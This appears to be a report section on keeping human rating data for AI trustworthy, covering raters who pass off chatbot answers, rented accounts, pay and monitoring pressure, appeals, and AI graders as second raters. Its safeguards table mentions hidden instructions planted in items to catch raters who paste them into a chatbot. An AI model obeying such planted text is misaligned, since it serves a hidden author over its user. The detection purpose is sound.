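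Raters who substitute a chatbot's answers for their own can also pass the usual quality checks, since a chatbot may do very well on gold questions. A developer can include some questions that popular chatbots answer wrongly and experts answer correctly. A rater who repeatedly makes a particular chatbot's mistakes deserves a closer look. The developer will need to replace these questions often as models improve.

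### Rented accounts and false identities

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on platforms such as Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Pay varies by country, so people in low-wage countries try to work through European or American accounts. One of the reporters' contacts, who used a Kenyan phone number, tried to open an account in a Spanish resident's name. He used an internet connection that appeared to come from a Spanish home, and the resident only had to confirm a text message and upload a genuine photo ID.

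The reporters also posed as an account owner looking for someone to do the work, and six people with a connection to Kenya replied. One said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the company was catching some of these accounts. Outlier told the reporters that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour for fraud. The size of the market is unclear, partly because some sellers are scammers, including one who took $100 from the reporters and never handed over an account.

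Problems can be worse when a company grows quickly. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine into a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with experts. Internal documents from 2023 and 2024 described gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the required degrees, and some people reportedly returned after Scale removed them. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data.

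Each of the usual safeguards has a gap:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and licence check | Invented people and false qualifications | A real doctor who passes the check, then rents out the account |
| Live interview | An account user who can't explain recent ratings | An expert who uses a chatbot between interviews |
| Timing data | Ratings made faster than anyone could read | Someone who waits before submitting a chatbot's answer |
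| Screen monitoring | A chatbot open on the work computer | A chatbot on a phone |
| Hidden instructions | An item that the rater pastes whole into a chatbot | Raters who remove the instructions, and models that ignore them |

Interviews are more useful if they continue after hiring. Someone who knows the field could call at short notice, check the rater's face against the ID and ask about two recent judgements. A psychiatrist who personally rated a reply as unsafe should be able to explain why, although an honest rater may forget an unremarkable judgement.

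Written reasons give reviewers more to examine than a bare label does. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five frequent users, by majority vote, identified the AI-written articles in a set of 300 almost perfectly. A two-sentence reason for a rating offers far fewer clues than an article, and text from today's models may be harder to recognise.

Automatic AI-text detectors are a poor basis for dismissing someone. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested them on 50,156 peer reviews. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the detectors often misclassified human-written reviews as AI-written when people had used AI to polish them. Internal instructions obtained by Cox prohibit the people who check OpenAI contractors' work from using detectors and require them to judge the overall pattern rather than a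 single clue.

A few raters may also give bad ratings on purpose, and one contractor told Cox they had done so. Skilled sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an unusual opinion. The simplest protection is to require at least two raters for every high-stakes label and to choose the second at random, so that two people cannot arrange to work together.

### Pay, pressure and surveillance

Expert rating can pay very well, but the work is often unstable. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more, and contractors for Mercor called the pay excellent in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). But Futurism reports that Mercor dropped thousands of contractors in 2025, then hired them back for a similar project at much lower pay.

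Unpaid time also lowers raters' effective hourly wage, which gives them a reason to rush through paid ratings. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites an estimate that workers on one platform spent 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid ones.

凤凰网 describes how pressure on raters can affect their work. Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she began, and on later projects she and her colleagues raced each other for new tasks. A retail expert saw the time allowed for one task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots for help, and then asked another whether the result sounded like AI.

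The same software can produce false data about honest workers. Chris, a television writer, feared losing his place if he worked too slowly, so he turned off the timer while he read the instructions and sometimes finished tasks unpaid. Managers would have seen a fast worker and might have concluded that the time limit was generous. The software also prompted him to confirm that he was still working if he didn't type for several minutes. That is a bad rule for raters, who may need several minutes to read a long reply carefully.

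These individual accounts don't show how much bad conditions lower accuracy overall, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. Still, the ICML reviewers also cited workload and time pressure, although most of them had no pay at stake. A developer could cheaply test the effect of time pressure by giving randomly chosen raters a longer time limit and comparing their mistakes on gold questions with other raters' mistakes.

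Monitoring needs an appeals process because even a good test for cheating will flag some innocent people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use a chatbot, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 40 chatbot users and about 48 honest raters. If the developer dismisses everyone flagged, more than half of those dismissed will have done nothing wrong.

The instructions Cox obtained forbid reviewers to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, since that would make AI use easier to hide. But raters can't answer an accusation if they don't know what it is. AlgorithmWatch also quotes an Outlier worker in India who compared AI answers for about three days, then lost the account for an unspecified breach of policy and received no proper explanation or pay.

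A reasonable compromise is to keep the detection method secret but show raters the disputed items and let them explain their judgements to someone who did not make the accusation. The developer can suspend access while it investigates, but should still pay for work it has no good reason to reject. ICML's organisers had a person check every flag. They deleted the offending reviews, but removed reviewers from the pool only if more than half of their reviews had triggered the trap. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rules.

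Clear rules would prevent some violations. A developer should say whether raters may use a grammar checker, translate a passage or look up a drug with an AI search tool. Some ICML respondents suggested providing an approved chatbot that records how reviewers use it. A developer could give raters such a chatbot only after they have submitted an independent judgement.

### Can AI graders check the raters?

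An AI grader can rate every item at a much lower cost than a second expert. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, tested this on a medical school examination in which students interviewed actors playing patients. An examiner in the room and an AI model independently scored 8,405 checklist items and agreed on 89.5%. Three experts then rescored the 882 items on which they disagreed, without seeing either score.

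The experts reached a majority on 818 of the disputed items. The AI's score matched the majority on 65.5% of those, and the examiner's score matched on 27.9%. Examiners were often too generous. When the experts gave no credit, the examiner had agreed only 26.1% of the time.

The researchers also had experts check 752 of the items on which the examiner and the AI agreed, and the experts confirmed 99.1% of them. If that rate holds for all the agreed items, accepting them automatically would let through about 70 errors while saving roughly 90% of the experts' work. Overall, the examiners would have been wrong on about 8% of items and the AI on about 4%.

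The comparison probably favours the AI somewhat, because the AI and the experts scored transcripts, while the examiner scored a live conversation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their reference scores depend on the transcripts. Scoring a checklist of what a student asked is also easier than judging whether a chatbot's reply is safe, so a developer should expect more disputes and more shared mistakes than in this study.

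A high confirmation rate can also hide serious failures when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and a physician and an AI grader each miss 20% of those. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same two replies. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives six shared misses. In that second case, if neither flags any safe replies, 99.4% of the labels they agree on will be correct, but both will have passed 12% of the unsafe replies.

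AI graders can be inconsistent too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models grade the same material three times and measured how well each agreed with itself. On one set of chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. Newer and larger models did better on another task, and current ones may be more consistent. A developer can check its grader by running it several times on a sample. The developer should also use the same version of the grader while tracking rater drift, because an update could make every rater seem to change at once.

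Raters who see the AI's answer may simply accept it. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowd workers chose which themes applied to quotations from community discussions. When they worked alone, their majority view included 40% of the labels GPT-4 chose. When they saw its suggestions first, that share rose to 81–87%. GPT-4's measured performance also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only because the researchers compared its labels with human labels it had influenced.

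The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster. The share who failed basic comprehension questions did not change significantly, so simple gold questions would not have revealed the influence. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists. Experts might resist better, but *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

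The examination study avoided this influence by keeping the scores separate, and a developer can do the same by hiding the AI's label until the rater has submitted their own. When experts check labels on which the rater and the AI agree, their sample should include many conversations about dangerous subjects, such as drug doses and self-harm, because a random sample would contain very few replies that both wrongly passed.
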